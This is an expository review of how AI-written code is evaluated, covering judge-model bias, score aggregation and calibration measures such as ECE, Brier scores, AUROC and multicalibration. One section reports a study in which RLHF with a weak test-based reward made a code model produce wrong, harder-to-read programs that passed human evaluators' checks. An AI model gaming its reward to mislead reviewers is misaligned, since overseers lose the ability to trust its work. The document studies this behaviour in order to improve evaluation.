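*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) suggests that presentation still matters. The study had judge models choose the better of two answers, and added notes about the answers without changing the code. One note described one answer as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia" and the other as plain. When the answers were sets of unit tests, this note lowered the accuracy of a GPT-based judge from 77.46% to 62.51%. The other two judges were small open models, so the study covers little of the current range of models.

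*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict a program's output, which a judge must often do. Their accuracy generally fell slightly when the programs were rewritten without changing their meaning or when the inputs were changed, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially. Anyone who relies on a judge should therefore measure that model's bias rather than assume a newer model has none.

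### Programs that look right to people

People can also approve wrong programs because the code looks right, and training can make this worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Human ratings are expensive, so developers usually train with an automatic substitute.

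In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. They therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder with a reward based on only the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. This weak reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

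Ten students with experience in Python then judged programs for 250 problems, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for confident, correct judgements. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share of programs that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions got wrong, the share of wrong programs the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

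The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

The trained model's wrong programs were also less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branches and loops. In one example, the original model put its main logic in a short function named `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions instead, and the evaluators resorted to testing. Its program passed every test they wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

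Looking right is therefore different from fluency, because here it meant passing the checks that a person makes in ten minutes, which a hard-to-read program can do. A separate fluency score would probably have fallen after training, even as approval rose. The experiment can't show how much of the extra error came from poor readability, because training also made the programs better at passing simple tests.

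The weak reward seems to have been the main cause. Wen and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for passing all the tests, and had people evaluate it on 160 of the problems. This version wrote more correct programs, and wrong approvals increased much less than with the weak reward. The evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched the results better.

The experiment used a small model and only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained with the weak reward, but the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Larger models might mislead people more or less than this one. The experiment still shows that approval by capable people, even when they have time to run the code, can be a poor substitute for a thorough set of tests.

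### Putting the rubric to the test

Moon and colleagues' method can be extended to check any rubric. The evaluator prepares pairs of answers that differ in only one quality, and raters score them without knowing which answers form a pair. Each score should change only when its own quality does. The all-pairs program, with the note "Checks every pair", provides three such pairs:

| Change to the answer | Correctness | Coherence | Fluency |
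|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the tidy code with the ugly code | same | same | falls |
| Delete `abs` from the comparison | falls | same | same |
| Change the note to "Checks each number against the next" | same | falls | same |

The ugly code behaves the same as the tidy code. Without `abs`, the code is as readable as before and still checks every pair, but it gives wrong answers. The new note is as well written as the old one but false.

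If the correctness score drops in the first row, style is affecting it, and if the fluency score drops in the second, raters are counting the bug against both scores. GPT-4o failed this kind of check on C++ because a two-word comment changed its judgments of correctness.

A useful check needs many pairs. The evaluator should also have each rater score some unchanged answers twice, because scores vary a little from one reading to the next, and only a change larger than that variation counts as a fault in the rubric.

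Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Farrag gave reviewers the results of running each task's examples, 96 rejections of correct programs became acceptances and 57 acceptances became rejections. The average rejection rate moved by only 1.5 points. Some of these reversals were probably random, but counting them in each direction shows that the verdicts were unstable.

Building good pairs takes care because fixing a bug can make an accurate comment false. The evaluator then has to update the comment too, or the pair will also differ in coherence. The check also covers only the edits included in the pairs. For example, a judge that ignores comments may still reward padding.

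### Combining the scores

Once the scores are separate, evaluators often combine them again. Suppose a wrong but polished program scores 0 for correctness, 5 for coherence and 5 for fluency, like the neighbours program with an accurate note. A correct but ugly program with one inaccurate comment scores 5, 3 and 1. Their averages are:

- Wrong and polished: (0 + 5 + 5)/3 = 3.33
- Correct and ugly: (5 + 3 + 1)/3 = 3.00

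Suppose a program that doesn't work scores 0 for correctness and averages 5 for coherence and fluency, while a working program scores 5 for correctness and averages 2 for the other two. If all three scores have equal weight, the broken program gets the higher overall score. Giving correctness more weight can reverse this. If correctness has weight w and the other two scores share the rest equally, the broken program gets 5(1 − w) and the working one gets 5w + 2(1 − w). The working program scores higher when w is above 0.375.

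That weight isn't enough for every pair. A correct program with 0 for both other qualities gets only 5w, so it beats the polished wrong program only if w is above 0.5. If the correctness score also gives partial credit, the required weight is higher. The neighbours program passed five of seven tests, so it would score 3.57 out of 5 for correctness. To rank every correct program above it, correctness would need more than 78% of the weight.

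Averaging still has the advantages of producing a single number that uses all the information and limiting the damage from a mistake in one score. If an unfair test fails a good program, an equally weighted average drops by 1.67 points instead of falling to zero. Averaging makes most sense when strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another, as with several aspects of style. *Consistency-Driven Co-Evolution for Self-Supervised Cross-Representation Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum of five scores for code that draws charts, where an inaccurate colour matters but doesn't make the chart useless.

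Asking for one overall preference also combines the qualities, but hides the weights. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' choices between two pieces of AI-written code or two chat answers with those of 13 judges. It used statistical models to estimate how much each quality influenced the choices. For code completions, the judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked and less to its clarity. In chats about code, judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones. The best judges agreed with developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance.

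Another option is to require correctness first. A program that fails its tests gets zero, and the other scores only rank the programs that pass. This suits a decision about which program to use, because polish doesn't make up for wrong answers. It also removes the incentive for a model in training to make wrong programs more attractive. But it relies heavily on the tests, and an excellent program can get zero because a test requires a function name that the task never mentioned.

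Comparing quality only among programs that pass can also be unfair to the stronger model. Suppose one model solves ten easy tasks with an average fluency of 4 and ten hard tasks with an average of 2, so its overall average is 3. A weaker model that solves only the easy tasks, with an average fluency of 3.5, appears to write more fluent code, although its code is less fluent on the tasks that both solved.

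*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) compares code quality only on tasks that every model solved. The study tested seven models on 185 Python tasks, using two prompts for each task. With the standard prompt, the models' correctness ranged from 77.3% to 98.9%. All 14 combinations of model and prompt solved 120 of the tasks, and on those no model was best on every measure of quality. Using only these tasks makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the harder ones, where readability may matter more.

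The third option is a profile, which reports the scores side by side, as in (0, 5, 5) and (5, 3, 1). Siddeeq and colleagues don't calculate a combined score because "any weighting would encode a preference we cannot justify from the data". A profile lets each reader apply their own priorities. Someone who needs an answer today is better off with the ugly program, while a programmer with time to repair the code might prefer the neighbours program, which needs only one extra line to sort the list. But profiles often don't produce a ranking, so readers who need one may average the scores themselves.

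It's usually best to publish the separate scores and require correctness first whenever a decision needs a ranking. Evaluators can average several measures of style, as long as they leave out correctness and the model's stated confidence. They should compare that confidence with the correctness result alone. If a model is 95% sure that its program works, a high readability score shouldn't count in favour of that estimate.

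## Calibration and its measures

To compare confidence with correctness, an evaluator needs the probability the model stated for each program and a 1 or 0 for whether the program passed verification. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks in use already make both available. They reviewed nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

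*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes 82 major measures, but studies of code mostly use the same few. A small example shows how those few differ. A model writes 100 programs. It states a confidence of 0.9 for 60 of them, and 45 of those pass the hidden tests. It states 0.6 for the other 40, and 12 of those pass.

### Fixing the event first

Let P be the confidence a model states for a program, and let Y be 1 if some chosen event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

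Pr(Y = 1 | P = p) = p

The evaluator has to choose the event before asking for the probability. The same program can have different probabilities for "it compiles", "it passes the hidden tests" and "a maintainer would merge it". A program can't pass its tests without compiling, so compiling is at least as likely as passing. A merge may be much less likely. In the maintainer study, reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. If a model correctly gives an 80% chance of passing the tests, that number could be about 40 points too high for a reader who takes it as the chance of a merge.

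Two automatic checks of the same code can disagree. When Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete single lines in real projects, 33% of the completions passed the tests but only 24% matched the original line exactly. About 7% of the exact matches failed the tests, because some tests were flaky, meaning that their result depended on things like network conditions. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three definitions of success for models that revise existing code: the revision matches the developer's own exactly, it brings the code closer to the developer's version, or it clears a warning from a code-checking tool without setting off another. A revision that gets only partway to the developer's version therefore meets the second definition but not the first.

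It is therefore better to ask a model "What is the probability that this program passes all the hidden tests?" than "How sure are you?", because the first question specifies an event that somebody can check. It is the same event as in the 100-program example.

Calibration also depends on the tasks. A model that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every program is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where 70% of its programs pass, but overconfident on a harder one.

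### The reliability diagram and ECE

The simplest check is to group the programs by stated confidence and see how many passed:

| Stated confidence | Programs | Passed | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and pass rate on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Both points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that the diagram doesn't show how many cases are behind each point. A point based on two programs can look the same as one based on two thousand, so it helps to print the counts.

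Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If group k contains n_k of the N programs,

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) × |pass rate_k − average confidence_k|

In the example, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.21. The worst possible value is 1. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states a confidence of 1.0 and is right 20% of the time, for an ECE of 0.8. Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest single gap (0.30 in the first example), for uses where the worst case matters more than the average.

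ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. An underconfident model with confidences of 0.6 and 0 for the two groups would also have an ECE of 0.21.

A more serious problem is that a model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing programs that pass from programs that fail. Of the 100 programs, 57 passed. If the model had given every program a confidence of 0.57, they would all fall in one group with a gap of zero, so the ECE would be zero. But these confidences would not help a reviewer who has time to check only 40 programs. With the original confidences, the reviewer can check the 40 programs that got 0.6 and will find 28 of the 43 failures. If every program had 0.57, the reviewer would have to pick at random and would find about 17.

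### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, compares each probability with its own outcome instead of with a group average:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A program that passes at a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that fails at 0.9 adds 0.81. At 0.6, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the example's 100 programs is (45 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.16 + 28 × 0.36)/100 = 0.246. The 15 programs that failed at 0.9 account for about half of that.

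It is hard to say whether 0.246 is good, because the score depends heavily on how often programs pass. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) makes the point with a rainforest where it rains almost every day, so that someone who forecasts a 95% chance of rain every day gets an excellent Brier score with no meteorology at all. The skill score therefore compares the model with a forecaster who always states the overall pass rate r, and whose Brier score is r(1 − r):

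Skill = (r(1 − r) − Brier) / (r(1 − r))

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, always stating the pass rate scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Here the reference is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.2451, very close to the model's 0.246, so the skill score is about zero (−0.004). Even small positive values can be useful. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches.

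When nearly all programs pass or nearly all fail, the reference score is very small and the skill score can vary widely. A Brier score of 0.10 gives a skill score of 0.59 if 57% of programs pass, but −1.1 if 95% pass.

### AUROC

A skill of zero seems harsh for a model whose confident programs passed two and a half times as often as its doubtful ones. AUROC measures that ability to tell programs apart, which is called discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen program that passed has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen one that failed, counting a tie as half:

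AUROC = Pr(P₊ > P₋) + ½ Pr(P₊ = P₋)

Pairing each of the 57 passing programs with each of the 43 failing ones gives 2,451 pairs. The passing program has the higher confidence in 45 × 28 = 1,260 pairs, and the two programs tie in 45 × 15 + 12 × 28 = 1,011. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (1,260 + 505.5)/2,451, or 0.72. Random guessing would give 0.5.

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences. The model could have stated 0.09 and 0.06, or 0.999 and 0.998, and the AUROC would still be 0.72. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that answers given 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. *Functional Entropy* (2026) tested a score based on how similar several generated programs are to each other. The score's AUROC was reasonable, but on SQL and Java its ECE and Brier score were about as bad as those of the weakest methods tested.

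### Why restating the same groups helps

Suppose the model had kept the two groups but stated 0.75 and 0.30, the rates at which they actually passed.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | Skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.2460 | −0.004 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.1965 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 0.57 for all | 0 | 0.2451 | 0 | 0.50 |

The order of the programs hasn't changed, so AUROC stays at 0.72, but the skill score rises from nothing to 0.20. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed why in 1973, by splitting the Brier score into three parts. With r_k for the pass rate of group k and p_k for its stated confidence:

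- Reliability, Σ (n_k/N)(r_k − p_k)², is the cost of stating the wrong numbers. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.30² = 0.0495.
- Resolution, Σ (n_k/N)(r_k − r)², is the benefit of having separated the programs into groups with different pass rates. Here it is 0.6 × 0.18² + 0.4 × 0.27² = 0.0486.
- Uncertainty, r(1 − r), depends only on the overall pass rate. Here it is 0.2451.

The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, which here gives 0.0495 − 0.0486 + 0.2451 = 0.2460. Despite its name, the reliability term is better when it is low. The model's confidences separated programs more likely to be correct from those less likely to be, which lowered the score by 0.0486, but they were also exaggerated, which raised it by slightly more. Restating the confidences removes this reliability penalty and preserves the resolution.

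Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter way to calculate the same parts. Reliability is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus the Brier score of the restated forecasts, 0.2460 − 0.1965. Resolution is the reference score minus the Brier score of the restated forecasts, 0.2451 − 0.1965.

Siegert also argues that the long-run average is often too easy a reference to beat, because a forecaster may be able to use another simple pattern. The same problem would arise with code if, for example, the 60 programs were all for easy tasks and the 40 for hard ones. Someone who knew the usual pass rate at each level could state probabilities of 0.75 and 0.30 without reading the code, and would get a skill of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.72. Yet these forecasts would not help a user choose between two programs for the same task. An evaluator can check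 whether the scores reflect more than task difficulty by using each difficulty level's pass rate as the reference, or by computing AUROC only among tasks of similar difficulty.

### Bins and small samples

The example is unusually convenient because the model states only two confidence values. Average token probabilities and many other confidence scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so evaluators group similar values into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width. The choice of bins can change the measured calibration a lot.

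Suppose the model had stated 0.55 for the 60 programs (of which 45 passed) and 0.6 for the other 40 (of which 12 passed). These forecasts are bad because they rank the better group lower, giving an AUROC of 0.28. Guo and colleagues assign a value on the boundary to the lower bin, so with ten bins 0.55 and 0.6 fall in the same bin. The average confidence and pass rate in that bin are both 0.57, so ECE is zero. If boundary values go in the upper bin instead, the two groups are separated and ECE is 0.24.

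Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. For an image classifier they tested, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true figure was at least twice that. Binning also affects Murphy's three parts, which add up exactly to the Brier score only when each bin has a single stated value. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derive two more terms for the variation inside bins. With 0.55 and 0.6 in one bin, the three parts give 0.2451, but the Brier score is 0.2565.

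With few programs, adding bins can cause the opposite error and make ECE too high. Each bin's pass rate is a noisy estimate, and ECE counts every chance deviation as miscalibration because it averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel out. For example, a perfectly calibrated model that assigns a confidence of 0.75 to 60 programs and 0.30 to 40 would still have an average ECE of about 0.05 on batches of 100. If its confidences were instead spread evenly over ten values from 0.05 to 0.95, the average would be about 0.10.

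*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases were less biased than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with sample size. The paper recommends two corrected versions of ECE. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other uses the largest number of bins for which the success rate still rises from each bin to the next.

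HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so a difference of a few hundredths in ECE between two models could easily be noise. The Brier score needs no bins but is also noisy. In the 100-program example, the standard error of the skill score is about 0.09, so the measured score of zero is compatible with a true score of 0.1. Generating ten programs per task reduces the noise, but less than using ten times as many tasks would, because programs for the same task tend to pass or fail together.

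### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Consistent overconfidence is fairly easy to correct afterwards. The evaluator collects programs with known outcomes, fits a function from stated confidence to pass rate, and applies it to the confidence stated for new programs.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, w and c:

corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(wz + c))

Here z is the log-odds of the stated confidence, ln(p/(1 − p)), though some studies use p itself or its logarithm instead. In the example, w = 1.09 and c = −1.29 turn 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.30. The curve also covers values the model hasn't stated yet, so a new program with a stated confidence of 0.8 would get about 0.55.

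Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that best matches the outcomes, without assuming an S-shape. It would also give 0.75 and 0.30 here. For the forecasts of 0.55 and 0.6, where the pass rate falls as confidence rises, the best non-decreasing fit is a constant 0.57. Histogram binning is simpler still and replaces each confidence with the pass rate of its bin.

The more flexible methods need more data. According to Kumar and colleagues, histogram binning with B bins needs roughly B times as many labelled examples as Platt scaling to reach the same accuracy, because it estimates a separate pass rate for each bin. Spiess and colleagues, and later Lin and colleagues, chose Platt scaling because the other two methods are likely to overfit on software benchmarks, which often have only a few hundred tasks. Even Platt scaling needed more than 64 labelled examples to produce a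 positive skill score in Spiess and colleagues' experiments, and it kept improving into the hundreds. Lin and colleagues used between 1,615 and 1,917 examples per task.

The final score must come from different examples. The 0.1965 in the table is slightly optimistic, because 0.75 and 0.30 came from the same 100 programs used to calculate it. Spiess and colleagues avoided this by fitting the correction on four-fifths of the data, applying it to the remaining fifth, and repeating until every fifth had been corrected.

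The examples used to fit a correction must also resemble the programs it will be applied to. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a correction on one set of short Python exercises and used it on another, the skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted one on single-line completions and used it on the exercises, the score fell from 0.12 to −1.28. GPT-3.5 passed about a third of the completions and about two-thirds of the exercises, so a correction that was right for the completions was far too pessimistic for the exercises. A team that calibrates a model on a public benchmark and then uses the correction on its own code takes a similar risk.

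Rescaling can also produce a very low ECE when confidence has nothing to do with correctness, because the best-fitting curve is then almost flat and every program gets roughly the overall pass rate. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse. Across all their models and tasks, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but many of the rescaled scores had a skill of about zero, and for program repair rescaling didn't usefully improve skill. Lin and colleagues therefore also report how many of ten equal bins the rescaled confidences occupy, and disregard the ECE if they occupy only one.

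Platt scaling with a positive w can't improve AUROC because it doesn't change how the programs rank by confidence. If a model's confidence scores don't separate correct programs from incorrect ones, Platt scaling can only bring those scores closer to the overall share of programs that are correct.

### Calibration within groups of programs

Suppose half of the 60 programs that now have a confidence of 0.75 are in Python and half are in Rust. If 28 of the Python programs and 17 of the Rust programs passed, the total is still 45, and the model is still perfectly calibrated overall. But its confidence is 18 points too low for Python and 18 points too high for Rust, and a Rust programmer doesn't benefit from the errors canceling.

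*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a stricter standard that requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The motivation was fairness, since a lender could give everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying, which is calibrated but unfair to those who are sure to repay. The groups may overlap, so a single program can belong to the groups of Rust programs, long programs and difficult programs.

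The collection can't include every possible group, because only a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would be calibrated on all of them. For example, a model that gave the failing programs any chance of passing would be overconfident about that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to reasonably large groups that can be identified from the available data without knowing the outcomes.

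Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, applied multicalibration to code. They had three open models (Qwen3-Coder-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1) write ten programs for each task in three benchmarks, two of which cover many programming languages, for a total of 171,420 programs. As the starting confidence that a program would pass all its tests, they used an average token probability over the whole output, including the model's reasoning. They grouped programs by complexity, length and language, and kept all the programs and translations for each problem together in either the fitting set or the test set.

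Their most successful multicalibration method repeatedly finds the combination of group and confidence range with the largest error and refits the confidences there with a small Platt-like curve. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark with usable results, the average skill score was −0.73 for the raw confidences, 0.15 after Platt scaling and 0.35 after this method.

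For Qwen3-Coder on one of the multilingual benchmarks, McEval, they also measured the average squared gap between confidence and pass rate inside each group:

| Group | Raw | Platt scaling | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| High complexity | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Python | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Lua | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Rust | 0.556 | 0.250 | 0.036 |

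Because the gaps are squared, the Rust figures correspond to typical gaps of about 75, 50 and 19 percentage points. A single curve for all languages was good enough for Lua but left the confidences for Rust still far off. When Campos and colleagues used only one kind of grouping, language helped most and complexity least, but using all three together worked best.

Full multicalibration may be unnecessary for these data. A simpler method, which adds a fixed correction for each group so that the group's average confidence equals its pass rate, also averaged 0.35. So most of the gain seems to come from taking language, length and complexity into account at all. In Murphy's terms, that information adds resolution, which Platt scaling can't do. An older multicalibration method, based on histogram binning, overfitted and had a negative skill score in six of the eight cases.

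One of the most impressive results was for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, where skill rose from 0.19 with Platt scaling to 0.76 with multicalibration. But most of the model's failures there were answers with no runnable code, which a method that uses code length can probably identify easily. Qwen3-Coder is a better test because Campos and colleagues repeated its analysis without such answers. Multicalibration still reached a skill of 0.42, compared with 0.28 for histogram binning, although its ECE was slightly worse (0.069 versus 0.050).

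Lin and colleagues' local Platt scaling automatically clusters similar code revisions and fits a separate curve to each cluster. Across 14 open models, it improved on a single curve, mainly for revisions that respond to a reviewer's comments and less for fixes to bugs and security flaws.

### What faulty tests do to the measurements

All of these measures use the test result as the ground truth, which is right by definition when the model is giving its confidence that the program passes the tests. But if the model is giving its confidence that the program is correct, errors in the tests show up as errors in that confidence.

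Suppose the tests fail a share b of the right programs and pass a share a of the wrong ones, whatever the model's confidence. Among programs that are correct with probability p, the right ones that pass make up p(1 − b), and the wrong ones that pass make up (1 − p)a. The observed pass rate is therefore

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a model is perfectly calibrated for correctness, 80% of the programs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Suppose the tests fail 20% of correct programs (b = 0.2) and pass 10% of incorrect ones (a = 0.1). The observed pass rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the model looks 14 points overconfident.

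On a reliability diagram, this perfect model's points lie on a straight line from a pass rate of 0.1 at zero confidence to 0.8 at full confidence. The line crosses the diagonal at a/(a + b), which is one third here. The model looks overconfident above that point and underconfident below it. For example, when it states a confidence of 0.1, 17% of the programs pass.

Lenient tests can instead hide a model's overconfidence. If the tests pass every correct program (b = 0) and 30% of incorrect ones (a = 0.3), a set of programs that is 60% correct will have a 72% pass rate. A model that states 0.72 confidence in those programs then looks perfectly calibrated, though its confidence is 12 percentage points too high.

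An evaluator who knows a and b can recover the true rate from an observed pass rate q as (q − a)/(1 − a − b). If the tests in the 100-program example had b = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the observed rates of 0.75 and 0.30 would correspond to true rates of 0.93 and 0.29. The model's stated confidence of 0.9 would then be slightly too low, and its 0.6 would still be far too high. Its AUROC for correctness would be 0.85 instead of 0.72. Platt scaling on these test verdicts would have lowered the 0.9 to 0.75, moving it further from the true rate of 0.93.

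Both a and b are hard to estimate. An audit that finds a share of a benchmark's tasks broken doesn't give either number directly, and the errors may not be spread evenly. For instance, tasks with vague descriptions may lower a model's confidence and also have unfair tests. The same flaws can distort comparisons between groups. A language model wrote the test cases for McEval, so some of the gap for Rust might come from the tests rather than from Qwen3-Coder.

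Evaluators can have experts recheck some of the verdicts, starting with the programs that failed even though the model was confident in them. With the error rates above, about 11 of the 15 programs marked wrong at 0.9 confidence would actually be right, compared with about 2 of the 28 marked wrong at 0.6. But correcting only the verdicts that contradict the model would make almost any model look better calibrated than it is, so the recheck also has to include a random sample of the verdicts that agree with the model.

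## Confidence in a single program

Evaluators can get a probability of success from a model in several ways, which often give different results for the same program. A report that a model was "90% confident" therefore means little without an explanation of how evaluators obtained the 90%.

### What gets called confidence

Five kinds of signal are in common use. For the neighbours program, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

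| Signal | How the evaluator gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities of the tokens as the model writes the code | average 0.96, product 0.09 |
| Probability of "True" | Show the model the task and the program, ask whether the program is correct, and read off the probability of the token "True" | 0.60 |
| Stated percentage | Ask for a number and read what the model writes | 95% |
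| Hedging words | Read the prose around the code | "This should work" |
| Willingness to submit | Let the model choose between handing in the program and declining | submits |

Token probability needs no extra question, but it measures how likely the program's text is, not whether the program works. If the model is asked whether the program is correct, the probability it gives to "True" at least concerns correctness. The model may also give some probability to answers that begin with neither "True" nor "False", so Spiess and colleagues also tested a normalised version, which divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.60 and "False" gets 0.20, the normalised value is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

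Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of confidence with current models. Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that some companies don't release them, and that a model that reasons in writing has largely settled its answer before the last token. If the reasoning ends with "so the code is correct", "True" will follow with a probability near 1, even if the reasoning was weak. An evaluator would have to repeat the reasoning many times and count how often the model judges the code correct.

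Any model can be asked to state, as a percentage, how confident it is that its program is correct. The timing of the question matters because a model can judge only the task before it writes any code, but afterwards it can also look for faults in the program.

### Turning hedging words into numbers

An evaluator can turn words of confidence into numbers by fixing their meaning in advance. In 1964 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent proposed that "almost certain" should mean about 93% and "probable" about 75%. The evaluator can give a model a similar list and have it choose a phrase, which amounts to choosing from a few percentages.

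If the model expressed its confidence in its own words, such as "this should work", the evaluator can ask a group of people what chance of success the phrase conveys and use their average answer. The evaluator can instead collect the programs that came with that phrase and use the fraction that passed. If 35 out of 50 passed, the phrase is assigned 0.70. This is histogram binning with phrases as the bins. The 0.70 fits those 50 programs by construction, so testing it requires new programs.

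The two methods measure different things. If readers take "this should work" to mean an 85% chance of passing, and only 70% of such programs pass, they overestimate the chance by 15 percentage points. Neither method is much use for a remark like "unsorted lists untested", which gives no probability but identifies an input for the reader to try.

### The founding study

In 2024, Spiess and colleagues compared most of these signals on code. They had GPT-3.5, Codex and the open model CodeGen2 write short functions, complete single lines in real Python projects, and repair one-line bugs. Code counted as correct if it passed the tests. One collection of 3,000 bugs had no tests, so repairs there had to match the developers' fix exactly.

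ECE ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 when confidence was measured by the average or the product of token probabilities. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote a faulty line for removing jobs from a list, and the line's average token probability was 91%. That wasn't unusual, since only 52% of lines with an average above 90% passed.

These are the ECE values for GPT-3.5, with its pass rate on each set of tasks:

| Signal | Line completion (33% pass) | HumanEval (65%) | MBPP (72%) | Defects4J repairs (19%) |
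|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| The same, normalised | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Stated percentage | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The average token probability had a small error on MBPP and a very large one on repairs, but the probability itself hardly changed. Adding each error to the pass rate suggests that it averaged around 0.8 or 0.9 on all four sets, so it was close to the pass rate only where most programs passed. The stated percentages followed the same pattern. The product of the token probabilities was too low instead, because multiplying the probabilities of a whole function's tokens gives almost zero. On MBPP, its error of 0.71 is nearly the entire pass rate.

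The best raw skill score was only about 0.05, for the probability of "True" on the Defects4J repairs. That set has 120 bugs, and when Spiess and colleagues looked more closely, they found no support for the impression of good calibration.

Platt scaling helped some signals. On HumanEval, the skill score for GPT-3.5 reached 0.15 with the product and 0.14 with the normalised probability of "True". The skill score for the stated percentage never exceeded 0.02 for any model on any task, even after rescaling, so the number a user would most naturally ask for contained almost no information about which programs worked. In 2026, *Functional Entropy* similarly found that stated confidence in code was generally poorly calibrated, while results for the probability of "True" varied between benchmarks.

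Spiess and colleagues had more success when they showed GPT-3.5 five of its earlier completions, each labeled correct or incorrect, before asking whether a completed line was correct. Random examples didn't help, but similar ones, chosen with the standard search formula BM25, raised the skill score from −0.15 to 0.08. After rescaling, the score was 0.15 with similar examples and 0 without any. The approach needs a large store of completions with known results, and some of the benefit may come from retrieving lines from the same project, where the same difficulties recur.

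All three models are several generations old, and none was a reasoning model, so the figures show how these signals can fail but not how often they fail today.

### Four small models in detail

Rathnasuriya and Yang published a more detailed study in October 2026. They tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models had to be open because part of the analysis used their internal states. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ (378 short exercises with extra tests) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that draw on 139 Python libraries).

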